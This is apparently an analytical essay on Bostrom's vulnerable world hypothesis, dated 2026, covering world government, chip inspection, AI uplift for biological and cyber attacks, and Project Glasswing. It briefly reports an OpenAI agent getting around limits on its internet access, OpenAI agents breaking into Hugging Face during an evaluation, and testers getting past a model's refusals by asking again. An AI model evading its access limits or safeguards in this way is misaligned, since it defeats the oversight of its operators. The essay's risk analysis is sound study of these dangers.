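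Hanson doesn't think a competent world government would necessarily be safer than an incompetent one. In an earlier post on Overcoming Bias, he predicted that a first attempt would probably promise too much and end badly, leaving people determined never to try again. He has since worried more about a world government that succeeds. *Beware Competent World Govt* imagines a futarchy, a system Hanson invented in which people choose measurable goals and betting markets help choose the policies to achieve them. If told to preserve itself and keep its residents content, it might prevent any rival from arising while humanity dwindled comfortably toward extinction. *Dangers of Competent Governance* adds that past governments may have left room for competition, and so for cultures to adapt, partly because they weren't competent enough to replace it.

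A body that only inspected weapons would avoid many of these problems, since countries could still compete over schools, taxes and medicine. Hanson asks whether simple, modular institutions might decay less. But Bostrom also wants a global body to have the power to regulate possible black-ball technologies, and since nobody knows in advance which technologies those are, officials could apply that power to a great deal of research.

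### Could a world state be the disaster?

The essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* goes further than Hanson and argues that Bostrom's proposed protection might make catastrophe more likely. It points out that states carried out the killings that came closest to his threshold for devastation. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 per cent of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20 per cent of Cambodia's. To prevent disaster for centuries, a world state would have to stay in power that long, so it would have reason to crush dissent and suppress inventions that might strengthen its opponents. It would also want the most dangerous weapons for itself.

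The Mongol example is weak, because global governance is supposed to prevent conquest. Cambodia is a stronger example. The Khmer Rouge were killing their own people, and they fell from power when Vietnam invaded, but a world state would have no outside country to invade it.

The essay also gives a reason to doubt that a world state would use its power well. Economists have long known that farm subsidies are wasteful, yet most governments pay them because a small, organized group benefits. A government that fails to solve an easy domestic problem, despite having the power to do so, might not solve a harder one after gaining more power.

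Some readers replied that the essay attacks a recommendation Bostrom never made. He gives a reason for stronger governance but leaves the overall verdict open. This reply works against the objection that a world state would threaten liberty or diversity, because Bostrom agrees that these concerns matter and says he has not weighed them. It doesn't answer the essay's main charge, made in the discussion, that the system would do more harm than good even if survival were all that mattered. If so, there may be no reason in favour to weigh against liberty. Bostrom avoids this conclusion by supposing that the governance is effective, but the essay disputes whether people could build and keep an effective institution.

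One commenter suggests that strong controls might be needed only during a period of unusual danger. That would leave less time for decay or abuse, but the officials in charge would have to decide that the danger had passed and give up their power.

The essay's alternative is faster progress by more people, so that antidotes arrive sooner after dangers. The same commenter objects that an antidote, once invented, still has to be installed everywhere. Suppose a dangerous invention is ten years away, its antidote is fourteen years away, and installing the antidote takes another ten. People are then exposed for fourteen years, from year 10 to year 24. If research goes twice as fast but installation still takes ten years, they are exposed for twelve years, from year 5 to year 17.

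### Agreements on AI in 2026

A race to build superintelligent machines could be a Type-2a problem. In 2026 some of the people in the race began asking to slow it down. An open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out in July. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

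OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models that month, after one of its agents got around limits on its internet access, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A company can pause or resume training without anyone else's consent, and its pause doesn't bind its rivals.

On 25 September the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Four days later President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable accord at the White House. It includes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's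 *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

The incident channel might keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, and auditors might find problems that a company has missed. But Bostrom's argument requires the power to stop a developer or government that is determined to carry on, and neither arrangement gives anyone that power.

### Checking a limit on AI

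A binding limit would also need inspectors whom both sides trusted. Computer chips are probably the easiest thing for them to count. The most advanced AI models need huge numbers of chips, and ASML makes nearly all the machines that print the best ones. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and visit data centres to confirm that it was still there.

To enforce a global ban on certain computing projects, inspectors would have to account for nearly all of the world's advanced chips. Suppose there are 10 million such chips and a forbidden project needs 100,000. Inspectors who accounted for 95 per cent would miss 500,000, enough for five secret projects, and they would need to account for more than 99 per cent to rule out even one. If researchers halved the number of chips needed every year, a project would need only 12,500 after three years, and inspectors would have to account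 for almost 99.9 per cent.

Knowing where the chips are isn't enough to determine how they are being used. The same data centre can be used to answer customers' questions one week and train a forbidden model the next. Inspectors would need reliable records of the work, but companies and armies won't want foreigners to see their models or military plans. The cryptographic tools behind structured transparency might eventually let operators prove that they had followed the rules without revealing anything else, but these tools currently require too much computation to be practical on this scale.

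Inspectors also have to find a violation in time. If they visit once a year, a six-month project could begin and end between visits. If they did catch a great power cheating, somebody would have to make it stop. Baruch tried to solve this enforcement problem by taking away the veto.

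## How far AI has cheapened mass destruction

Tracking almost every advanced chip in the world would be expensive and intrusive. Whether it would be worth doing depends partly on how much AI helps people who want to kill on an enormous scale. AI could give more of them the skill to use existing means of destruction, and it could speed up the discovery of new ones.

In the attack arithmetic, the first route raises the share of willing people who are able to attack, and perhaps the chance that an attempt succeeds. The second route can also produce a deadlier weapon, so it would take fewer successful attacks to devastate civilization.

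The first route matters because few people have had both the motive and the skill. An AI that teaches on request gives the skill to people who already have the motive. It might also replace accomplices. Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom" takes a team of five, so 8,000 willing people could form at most 1,600 teams, and only if they all found one another. If one person with an AI could do the work of five, there would be 8,000 potential attackers, and none would have to risk recruiting anyone.

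### Discovery by obedient machines

Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025) is mainly about discovery. He assumes that somebody has built artificial superintelligence (ASI), systems that outperform people at virtually any mental task and can act in the physical world. He thinks the power these systems would confer, whoever ends up using it, is a more basic danger than their escape from human control, which is the subject of much of the debate.

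He starts from the claim that deep knowledge of nature can't be made safe by keeping only the useful part. Quantum mechanics contributed to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons. An ASI that understood biology well enough to cure most diseases would be close to knowing how to cause new ones. It might also discover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could end humanity or kill more than 90 per cent of it. Nobody knows of such a recipe. If one exists, human scientists might take centuries to find it, or never find it, while an ASI might find it quickly.

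Nielsen equates the vulnerable world hypothesis with the existence of a recipe for ruin. Bostrom's hypothesis is easier to satisfy, so a world with no such recipe could still be vulnerable in his sense. Bostrom's version requires 15 per cent of the population to die, whereas Nielsen's requires 90, and it includes dangers that only governments could cause.

Suppose one major discovery in 10,000 is a black ball, and scientists make 100 such discoveries a year. The chance of at least one black ball within twenty years is about 18 per cent. If AI makes science ten times as fast, the chance rises to about 86 per cent. The urn still contains the same number of black balls, but people have much less time to prepare for them. AI would also speed up research on protection, though not necessarily the work of installing it.

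Developers hope to reduce this risk by aligning their systems, which means training them to behave as intended, including by refusing dangerous requests. Nielsen replies that people will never agree on which truths are too dangerous to reveal, and that armies and many open-source programmers won't want a system that holds back. The restrictions are also cheap to remove. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made a published model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent. Even a perfectly obedient artificial superintelligence would not remove the risk if the person it obeyed were dangerous.

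Nielsen argues that alignment research can make matters worse. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, developed a technique that uses people's ratings to teach a model how to behave. It made ChatGPT polite enough to become one of the most rapidly adopted consumer products in history, and that success helped start a race to build stronger systems. Companies will keep funding this kind of safety because customers want it, but they have much less reason to fund work that keeps dangerous technologies from spreading.

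This argument is persuasive about obedience but less so about alignment in general. A system clever enough to discover a recipe for ruin might also recognise where a line of research was heading, and its developers could train it to stop at that point. The system would then be carrying out differential technological development itself. But a rival's system might have no such training, which is why Nielsen calls alignment unstable. His argument therefore depends on several parties having ASI and at least one of them letting it search without limits. The charge against alignment researchers also depends on their work bringing ASI forward. If rivals would have built it just as soon, the researchers have done no harm by making some of it safer.

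Nielsen thinks the best objection is that institutions will respond to problems as they appear, as they have with thousands of earlier inventions, and will have AI to help. He expects this to work well in the short term. In a postscript he adds that people in 5000 BCE, if told how much destructive power each of their descendants would have, would have expected ruin because they couldn't foresee the rule of law. But institutions need some warning to respond this way, and experts can fail to provide it. Admiral William Leahy, speaking "as an expert in explosives", told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

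One of Nielsen's examples shows that the danger from AI depends on which obstacle it removes. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, believed there was a very simple way to make a bomb, and after he said so at least two people worked out plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because fissile material is so hard to get. An AI that improved the designs would change very little, but one that discovered an easy way to make the material would bring the world close to "easy nukes".

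### A trial with 153 novices

Nielsen is writing about future AI systems. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence about the first route with current systems. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, these novices worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly chose 77 of them to have access to AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

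Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded against 55 per cent. AI users also tended to get further before they failed. Their completion rate was higher for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues monitored.

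After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of completing a typical task by 1.42. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes no effect and even a reduced chance, but they put the probability that AI helps at 85.5 per cent.

The trial was too small for such hard tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish the core sequence. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI had no effect. The upper end of the pooled interval is more informative, because it indicates that a very large effect is unlikely for those models and users.

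Part of the explanation may be that novices couldn't tell when a model was wrong. The models often gave incorrect answers on one of the harder tasks, and people who used them more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their high scores on written virology tests, so a high score is a poor guide to what a beginner can do in the lab with the model's help.

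In an earlier example, 8,000 people are willing to release a germ that would devastate civilization, one in 100,000 of them can make it, and half of those succeed, so the chance of disaster is about 4 per cent. An uplift that multiplies the share who can make it by 1.42 raises the chance to 5.5 per cent, and one that multiplies it by 2.62 raises the chance to 10 per cent. Raising the chance to 50 per cent would take roughly a seventeenfold increase in that share.

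The uplift might compound over the steps of an attack, though the trial showed no sign of this. Multiplying the chance of completing each of five steps by 1.42 would multiply the chance of completing all five by almost six. Three compounding steps would give a factor of about 2.9, but the pooled model's estimate for the whole core sequence was 1.32, with an interval whose upper end was 2.35.

These figures cover only part of an attack. The participants had a working laboratory and chose from materials that Hong and colleagues had already bought. They did not have to combine the tasks into a single project, obtain anything suspicious, or spread anything. They were all trying to do well in a study, so their results are not evidence about motive.

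The models were also much weaker than those of late 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, became available to the participants only two weeks before the study ended. People have since had another year to learn how to use AI, so the upper limit of 2.62 is not reliable for current models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst case.

The British government gave a more worrying picture in December 2025, when it summarised two years of tests by its AI Security Institute (AISI). According to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AI was already helping non-experts do laboratory work "that would previously have been out of reach". The summary gives no success rates, so it is hard to compare with a randomized trial. The two findings are compatible if AI helps some people complete a task that would have stopped them, but helps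 few of them complete a whole sequence of tasks.

### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic has tested newer models itself. With each major release, it publishes a system card, a report on the model's capabilities and risks. The cards' two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons roughly match the two routes. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons with catastrophic potential and use them. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can stand in for the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

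In June 2026 Anthropic decided to treat its model Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, though it said it was hard to be fully confident. It concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, but found this much less clear than with earlier models. In September Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 also had CB-1 capabilities but did not reach CB-2.

The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a defensive exercise about a crop disease. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect plants from a hypothetical engineered pathogen. Three of the pairs included a specialist in plant disease, but two of the three pairs without one beat all three that had one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

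Anthropic suggests that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The result fits that explanation, but with only six pairs, the non-specialists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five even if all the pairs had been equally good. No pair worked without AI, so the graders could only estimate the time saved.

In another trial, which was closer to a real attack but still only on paper, five teams of three planned catastrophic biological scenarios with the model's help. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the most help in delivery and the least in acquiring and producing the agent. On examination, all of their plans had critical gaps.

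Help with delivery could matter a lot, since delivery is where Aum Shinrikyo failed. Nielsen quotes the historian Charles Townshend, who wrote that police found the group had enough sarin to kill more than four million people. The attack on the Tokyo subway killed thirteen. Such an estimate assumes almost perfect delivery, and the gap between the two numbers reflects how hard that is. A plan that impresses a reviewer may still fail in use, and Anthropic could not test whether any of the model's biological designs would work.

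Mythos 5's weaknesses lay mostly on the second route, because discovering a recipe for ruin would take originality and judgement that it lacked. It was good at combining published ideas but rarely produced an approach that reviewers considered new. It tended to propose complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work, and it sometimes carried on with a plan after identifying a flaw in it. It did better at narrower design problems. In a harmless test of designing genetic sequences, one of its eight attempts beat the best of 57 skilled people.

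Anthropic rates the catastrophic risk from new chemical and biological weapons as low for Mythos 5.1, but higher than for any of its previous models. Outsiders can check this only in part. MCNAIR's review of the public evidence points out that the CB-2 judgement depends heavily on exercises with human participants, which are slow and expensive to repeat. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome. That doesn't seem to have been the only influence, because treating the model as CB-1 obliges the company to block some requests from legitimate customers.

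Crossing either threshold would fall well short of proving a Type-1 vulnerability. Anthropic's definitions put no number on "catastrophic". A weapon that killed 10,000 people would surely qualify, but it would take 120,000 such attacks to kill 1.2 billion. CB-2 also concerns well-funded teams, so a model could reach it without giving a lone attacker any new capability. The danger would be greater if a team used such a model to invent something that was then easy to copy.

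### Attacks on computer networks

Testers can measure AI's ability to attack computers more directly, because a model can carry out the whole attack without a laboratory or a person to do physical work. AISI builds simulated company networks and has models try to take them over. One network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had also finished Cooling Tower, a network that includes industrial systems. In both tests, the model started with access to the network, which nobody was defending.

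AISI then built Zero Energy, a network with much stronger security and no planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) covers the results, released on 1 December.

| Reported | Network | Model | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
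| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

OpenAI's Astra models are a large jump from its GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported that Sol's result on The Last Ones in July was the best of any model AISI had tested. Sol never solved Zero Energy, however. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the next models it reported on beat that trend.

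Zero Energy was still easier to break into than a well-defended company's network. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some of the network's protections, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network had automatic defences but no people responding to alarms. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautions that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thinks the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones, and he considers it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

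Irregular's external evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but it recorded no successful attack on a fully hardened one. OpenAI applies the label "Critical" to models that can, among other things, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out this capability for Astra, and in September it classed the model as Critical.

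This is much stronger evidence of change than anything in biology. In a letter to business leaders in April, the British minister Liz Kendall wrote that the worst cyber attacks had long depended on "a small number of highly skilled criminals" but that this was changing, according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. AI raises the share of willing people who are able to attack. It can also raise their chance of success, because trying again takes little effort. A model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time has an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, although a real company might notice the first failure and block the rest.

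AI also invalidates the formula's assumption that each attacker makes only one attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful run on Zero Energy cost $168, so one person could start a thousand runs for $168,000. For computer attacks, the number of willing people may therefore matter less than how much harm each attack can do.

### Could computer attacks devastate civilization?

Computer attacks would meet Bostrom's definition only if they killed about 1.2 billion people or cut world GDP by more than half for over a decade. The duration is the harder part of the economic test to meet. If an attack stopped 60 per cent of world output and repairs then halved the remaining loss each year, the loss would fall below 50 per cent in about three months. Even an attack that stopped all output would meet the test only if repairs were so slow that more than half of the loss remained ten years later.

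The attack would also have to be extremely widespread. The United States and China together produce a little over 40 per cent of world output at market exchange rates, so even destroying both economies completely would not be enough without severe damage elsewhere. Computer attacks usually leave buildings, machines and workers intact. People can restore systems from backups, disconnect them, or run some of them by hand.

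Deaths on the required scale are conceivable if power, water and food supplies fail across several continents for months. That would take damage to equipment that can't be replaced quickly, or repeated attacks that did damage faster than engineers could repair it. Cheap AI makes repeated attacks more plausible. The kind of fragility Manheim describes would also help the attackers, since many companies rely on the same few services. But each wave would give defenders a reason to disconnect what they could and to fix the flaws the attackers had used, and later waves couldn't exploit flaws that had been fixed everywhere.

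A direct route to devastation therefore looks unlikely, though the probability is hard to estimate. Indirect routes are more worrying. An attack on a nuclear power's warning or command systems could help start a war in which most of the deaths would come from weapons governments already have. A thief could also steal the means for a biological attack. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the model.

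### Is there a Type-1 vulnerability now?

A Type-1 vulnerability requires a weapon that is both destructive enough and easy enough to use. The table shows how much AI appears to have changed each part of an attack so far.

| Part of the attack | Known biological weapons | Computer attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Modest help in mid-2025, probably more now | Very large help |
| Materials | Little help | Little needed besides computing |
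| Production | Little help | The model can do it |
| Delivery | Strong help on paper, untested in practice | The model can do it |
| Motive | No evidence of change | Little evidence of change |
| Harm per success | No evidence of change | Usually far below devastation |

A count of people willing to attack could miss some future attackers, because an AI system might attack when no person wants it to. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, though nothing about the incident suggests a system aimed at killing anybody. OpenAI says Astra played no part in it.

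On this evidence, AI has not yet created a Type-1 vulnerability. It has made computer attacks much easier, but those are probably not destructive enough to qualify. The biological weapons that might be destructive enough still require materials and production skills that AI does little to supply. For new weapons, the tests suggest that AI can usefully help experts but provides nothing resembling a recipe for ruin.

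This judgement could be wrong, and the lack of an attack so far is only weak evidence for it. If AI had raised the expected number of devastating attacks from almost none to one a year, there would still be a 37 per cent chance of no such attack in the first year. Anthropic's tests of newer models covered only plans and designs, and the trial in which people worked in a laboratory used models from 2025.

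That trial does suggest that the largest change could come from removing obstacles other than bench work. Five of the 76 people without AI completed the core tasks, so even perfect help could have raised the success rate only about fifteenfold, to 100 per cent. If one willing person in 100,000 can make the germ in the earlier example, and 6.6 per cent of novices can already do comparable bench work with a good laboratory and the internet, the other obstacles must be stopping all but about one in 6,600 of the people who can do that work. Some of those obstacles arise in acquiring and producing the agent, where Anthropic's teams said Mythos 5 had helped them least.

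## What a lead in AI buys defenders

If a future AI model made mass destruction easy, its developer would probably be one of a few very rich companies. The company could find the danger in testing before release and keep the model from the public. It could then give defenders access to it, and they would use it to find and fix weaknesses until another developer caught up and published a model that anyone could run. This is differential technological development within a period of months, and it works only if defenders can finish in that time.

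### Why rich developers get there first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the performance *p* of an AI model with the formula

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).

Here *i* is the money a developer spends on computing power to train the model, *f*ₕ converts that money into a number of calculations, and *f*ₐ converts those calculations into performance. Better chips improve *f*ₕ and better algorithms improve *f*ₐ. The same budget therefore buys a better model each year (the performance effect), and a model of a given quality costs less each year (the access effect).

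Suppose a dangerous capability appears once performance passes some level. The biggest spender gets there first, a mid-sized company gets there later, and eventually an individual can afford it. By then the biggest spender has a better model, which defenders could use against the weaker models. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost halved about every six months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the biggest spender's budget would be 21 months behind, and one with a hundredth would be about three and a half years behind.

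The leader's advantage shrinks if extra performance stops being useful. Software that reads handwritten digits has been over 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget would improve it very little. If an ordinary model were good enough to design a deadly toxin, a much better one might still not find an antidote. Pilz and his co-authors therefore warn that in some fields, perhaps including biotechnology, even a superior model may not be enough for defence.

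The basic model also assumes that people can use only the AI systems they train themselves. But some developers publish their models' parameters, and thieves might steal others. A terrorist with no budget therefore has to wait only until a well-funded company publishes a good enough model, rather than three and a half years for training to become cheap.

### Toner's case for adapting

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls the interval an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She is responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model parameters and building in safeguards. She accepts that terrorists will attempt attacks and that a single success could be catastrophic, but she doubts that anyone could indefinitely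 prevent such models from spreading.

Her main reason is that a ban of this kind has a fixed target. A government that only wants to watch the most advanced models can concentrate on the few largest computing clusters, but one that wants to stop anyone from having a model that could help a novice make smallpox has to block a level of capability that gets cheaper every year. Toner asks readers to imagine that a bomb needed less and less uranium as technology improved. Inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real inspectors have looked for enriched uranium, which is scarce. Even so, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

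Toner would rather use the delay to prepare. Against cyberattacks, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models into widely used security software, and planning how the economy would recover. Against biological attacks, she suggests screening DNA orders, developing broad vaccines and antiviral drugs, stockpiling protective equipment, and monitoring disease. She offers these only as examples, since she isn't an expert in either field. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise recommends reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread, as a complement to controlling who gets it.

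The buffer can start before the capability exists, as soon as people can clearly see it coming. So Toner wants better forecasts as well as modest delays in publishing new models. She thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, partly because OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. In the later trial with 153 novices, the models helped much less than that phrase suggests, at least as of mid-2025. A premature warning wastes some money, but early warning is necessary for defences that take years to build.

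The warning also has to be specific enough to act on. Meserole (2026), who runs the Frontier Model Forum, a body supported by the leading AI companies, told Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* that the hacking ability of the newest models should have surprised nobody. In early 2025, researchers had predicted that the best score on a test of software engineering would reach 87 per cent a year later. The leading models scored around 80 per cent at the start of 2026, and Anthropic then reported 93 per cent for Claude Mythos. AISI, however, counts the advances of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen. Both can be right, because a water company can't work out from a predicted test score what kind of break-in to expect.

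### How long the lead lasts

According to the research group Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have been an average of four months behind the best closed models in general capability since January 2026. The estimated lag is somewhat longer for cyber attacks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks, but on simulated networks it matched only a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. Lyptus Research estimates a lag of about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder.

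It's not clear that the lag is shrinking. AISI's figures have fallen from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on cyber attacks. AISI also warns that its figures don't predict how soon an open-weight model will repeat the jump to Mythos Preview.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that it is too late to keep AI's hacking abilities from attackers, which is a good reason not to rely on permanent restriction. But when CAISI, the American government's centre for evaluating AI, tested GLM-5.2, it found the model significantly less capable at cyber attacks than the strongest closed American models. That gap gives defenders a few months with better tools than most criminals have.

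Once a developer publishes a model, nobody can withdraw it. AISI got past V4-Pro's occasional refusals just by asking again. A long run on a simulated network cost about $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, so an attacker may pay much less than the first defenders did. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within about a year. Once a capability can run on those cards, watching large data centres would no longer reveal who was using it.

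Developers can lengthen the lead a little by delaying release or restricting access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai withheld GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks while vetted security partners tested it. Meserole worries more about rivals who train their own models on a stronger model's answers. Keeping the stronger model from the public gives those rivals fewer answers to copy, so restricted access might slow the spread of a capability as well as its misuse.

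### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start in April 2026 by letting about 50 organisations use Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). They included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Daily Security Review, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month*). About 150 more organisations joined by June, from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare (Plushcap, *Expanding Project Glasswing*). If open-weight models took seven months to catch up with Mythos Preview, an organisation that joined two months late would have five months to prepare instead of seven, and only two months if the models caught up in four.

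CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. The figure is from Anthropic's survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. Outsiders can't easily check these numbers. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, had already complained in June that the company wouldn't release details and that developers had fixed almost none of the flaws.

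Some partners did fix them quickly. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* claims that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

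The volunteers who maintain open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, have had a much harder time. Anthropic also uses the model to search this software and reports what it finds to them. By 22 May it had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 projects and knew of 97 fixes, according to figures quoted on a security mailing list by Openwall (2026). In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's records, with only 217 marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 of those findings and 15 of the fixes since September.

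That works out at fewer than six fixes per thousand findings. The true rate is probably higher, because maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing them and about 1,650 of the findings were duplicates. But a few unannounced fixes can't explain most of the gap. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a survey of 23 critical open-source projects, 11 of which had only one or two maintainers. They have to check each report before they can write a fix, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

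In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, fixing flaws matters more than finding them. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and an attacker finds 300 of them at random. If a defender finds 900 and fixes them all, the attacker is left with about 30 usable flaws, but if the defender fixes only 60 of the 900, the attacker still has about 282. The attacker also has good reason to steal the defender's list of unfixed flaws.

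So far the backlog doesn't seem to have caused a wave of attacks. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knew of attackers using only two. That is mildly reassuring, but attackers may not yet have had an equally good model for finding the rest.

### Astra and the people outside

OpenAI also restricted GPT-6 Astra after classing it as Critical for cyber attacks in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers received the full capabilities. OpenAI plans to widen defenders' access through a programme called Daybreak. The developer jyn describes Daybreak and Glasswing as efforts to fix flaws before open-weight models could find them, and notes that both companies have since sold these services as products. Higgins reports in *Open-source maintainers have thankless—but essential—jobs* that in October OpenAI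 researchers found a flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. The flaw was serious enough to put large parts of the web at risk, but one flaw is too little evidence to judge OpenAI's scheme by.

Choosing which defenders get access means deciding whose safety comes first. In October, Anthropic reorganised its scheme into three tiers, each with its own checks. Researchers and open-source maintainers with a good record can apply for the basic tier, but only organisations can apply for permission to stage practice attacks. The least restricted tier is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic and the US government vet this group together. A foreign electricity company might therefore need American officials' approval to get the best protection.

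An organisation outside these schemes still benefits when its suppliers are inside. A village school without access to Mythos still receives Firefox updates, but it needs help if its weakness is an old server that nobody maintains or a password that half the staff know. Meserole expects small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government to be especially vulnerable, because cheap automated attacks make it worthwhile to target places that skilled criminals used to ignore. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that a hospital can't adapt within a week, as a ransomware gang can.

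### Why software is the easy case

Software defenders can search for flaws with the same model an attacker would use, test a fix without endangering anyone, and copy it at almost no cost. Anthropic reports that an earlier Claude model found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in February 2026, and that Mozilla then shipped fixes to hundreds of millions of users in a single release.

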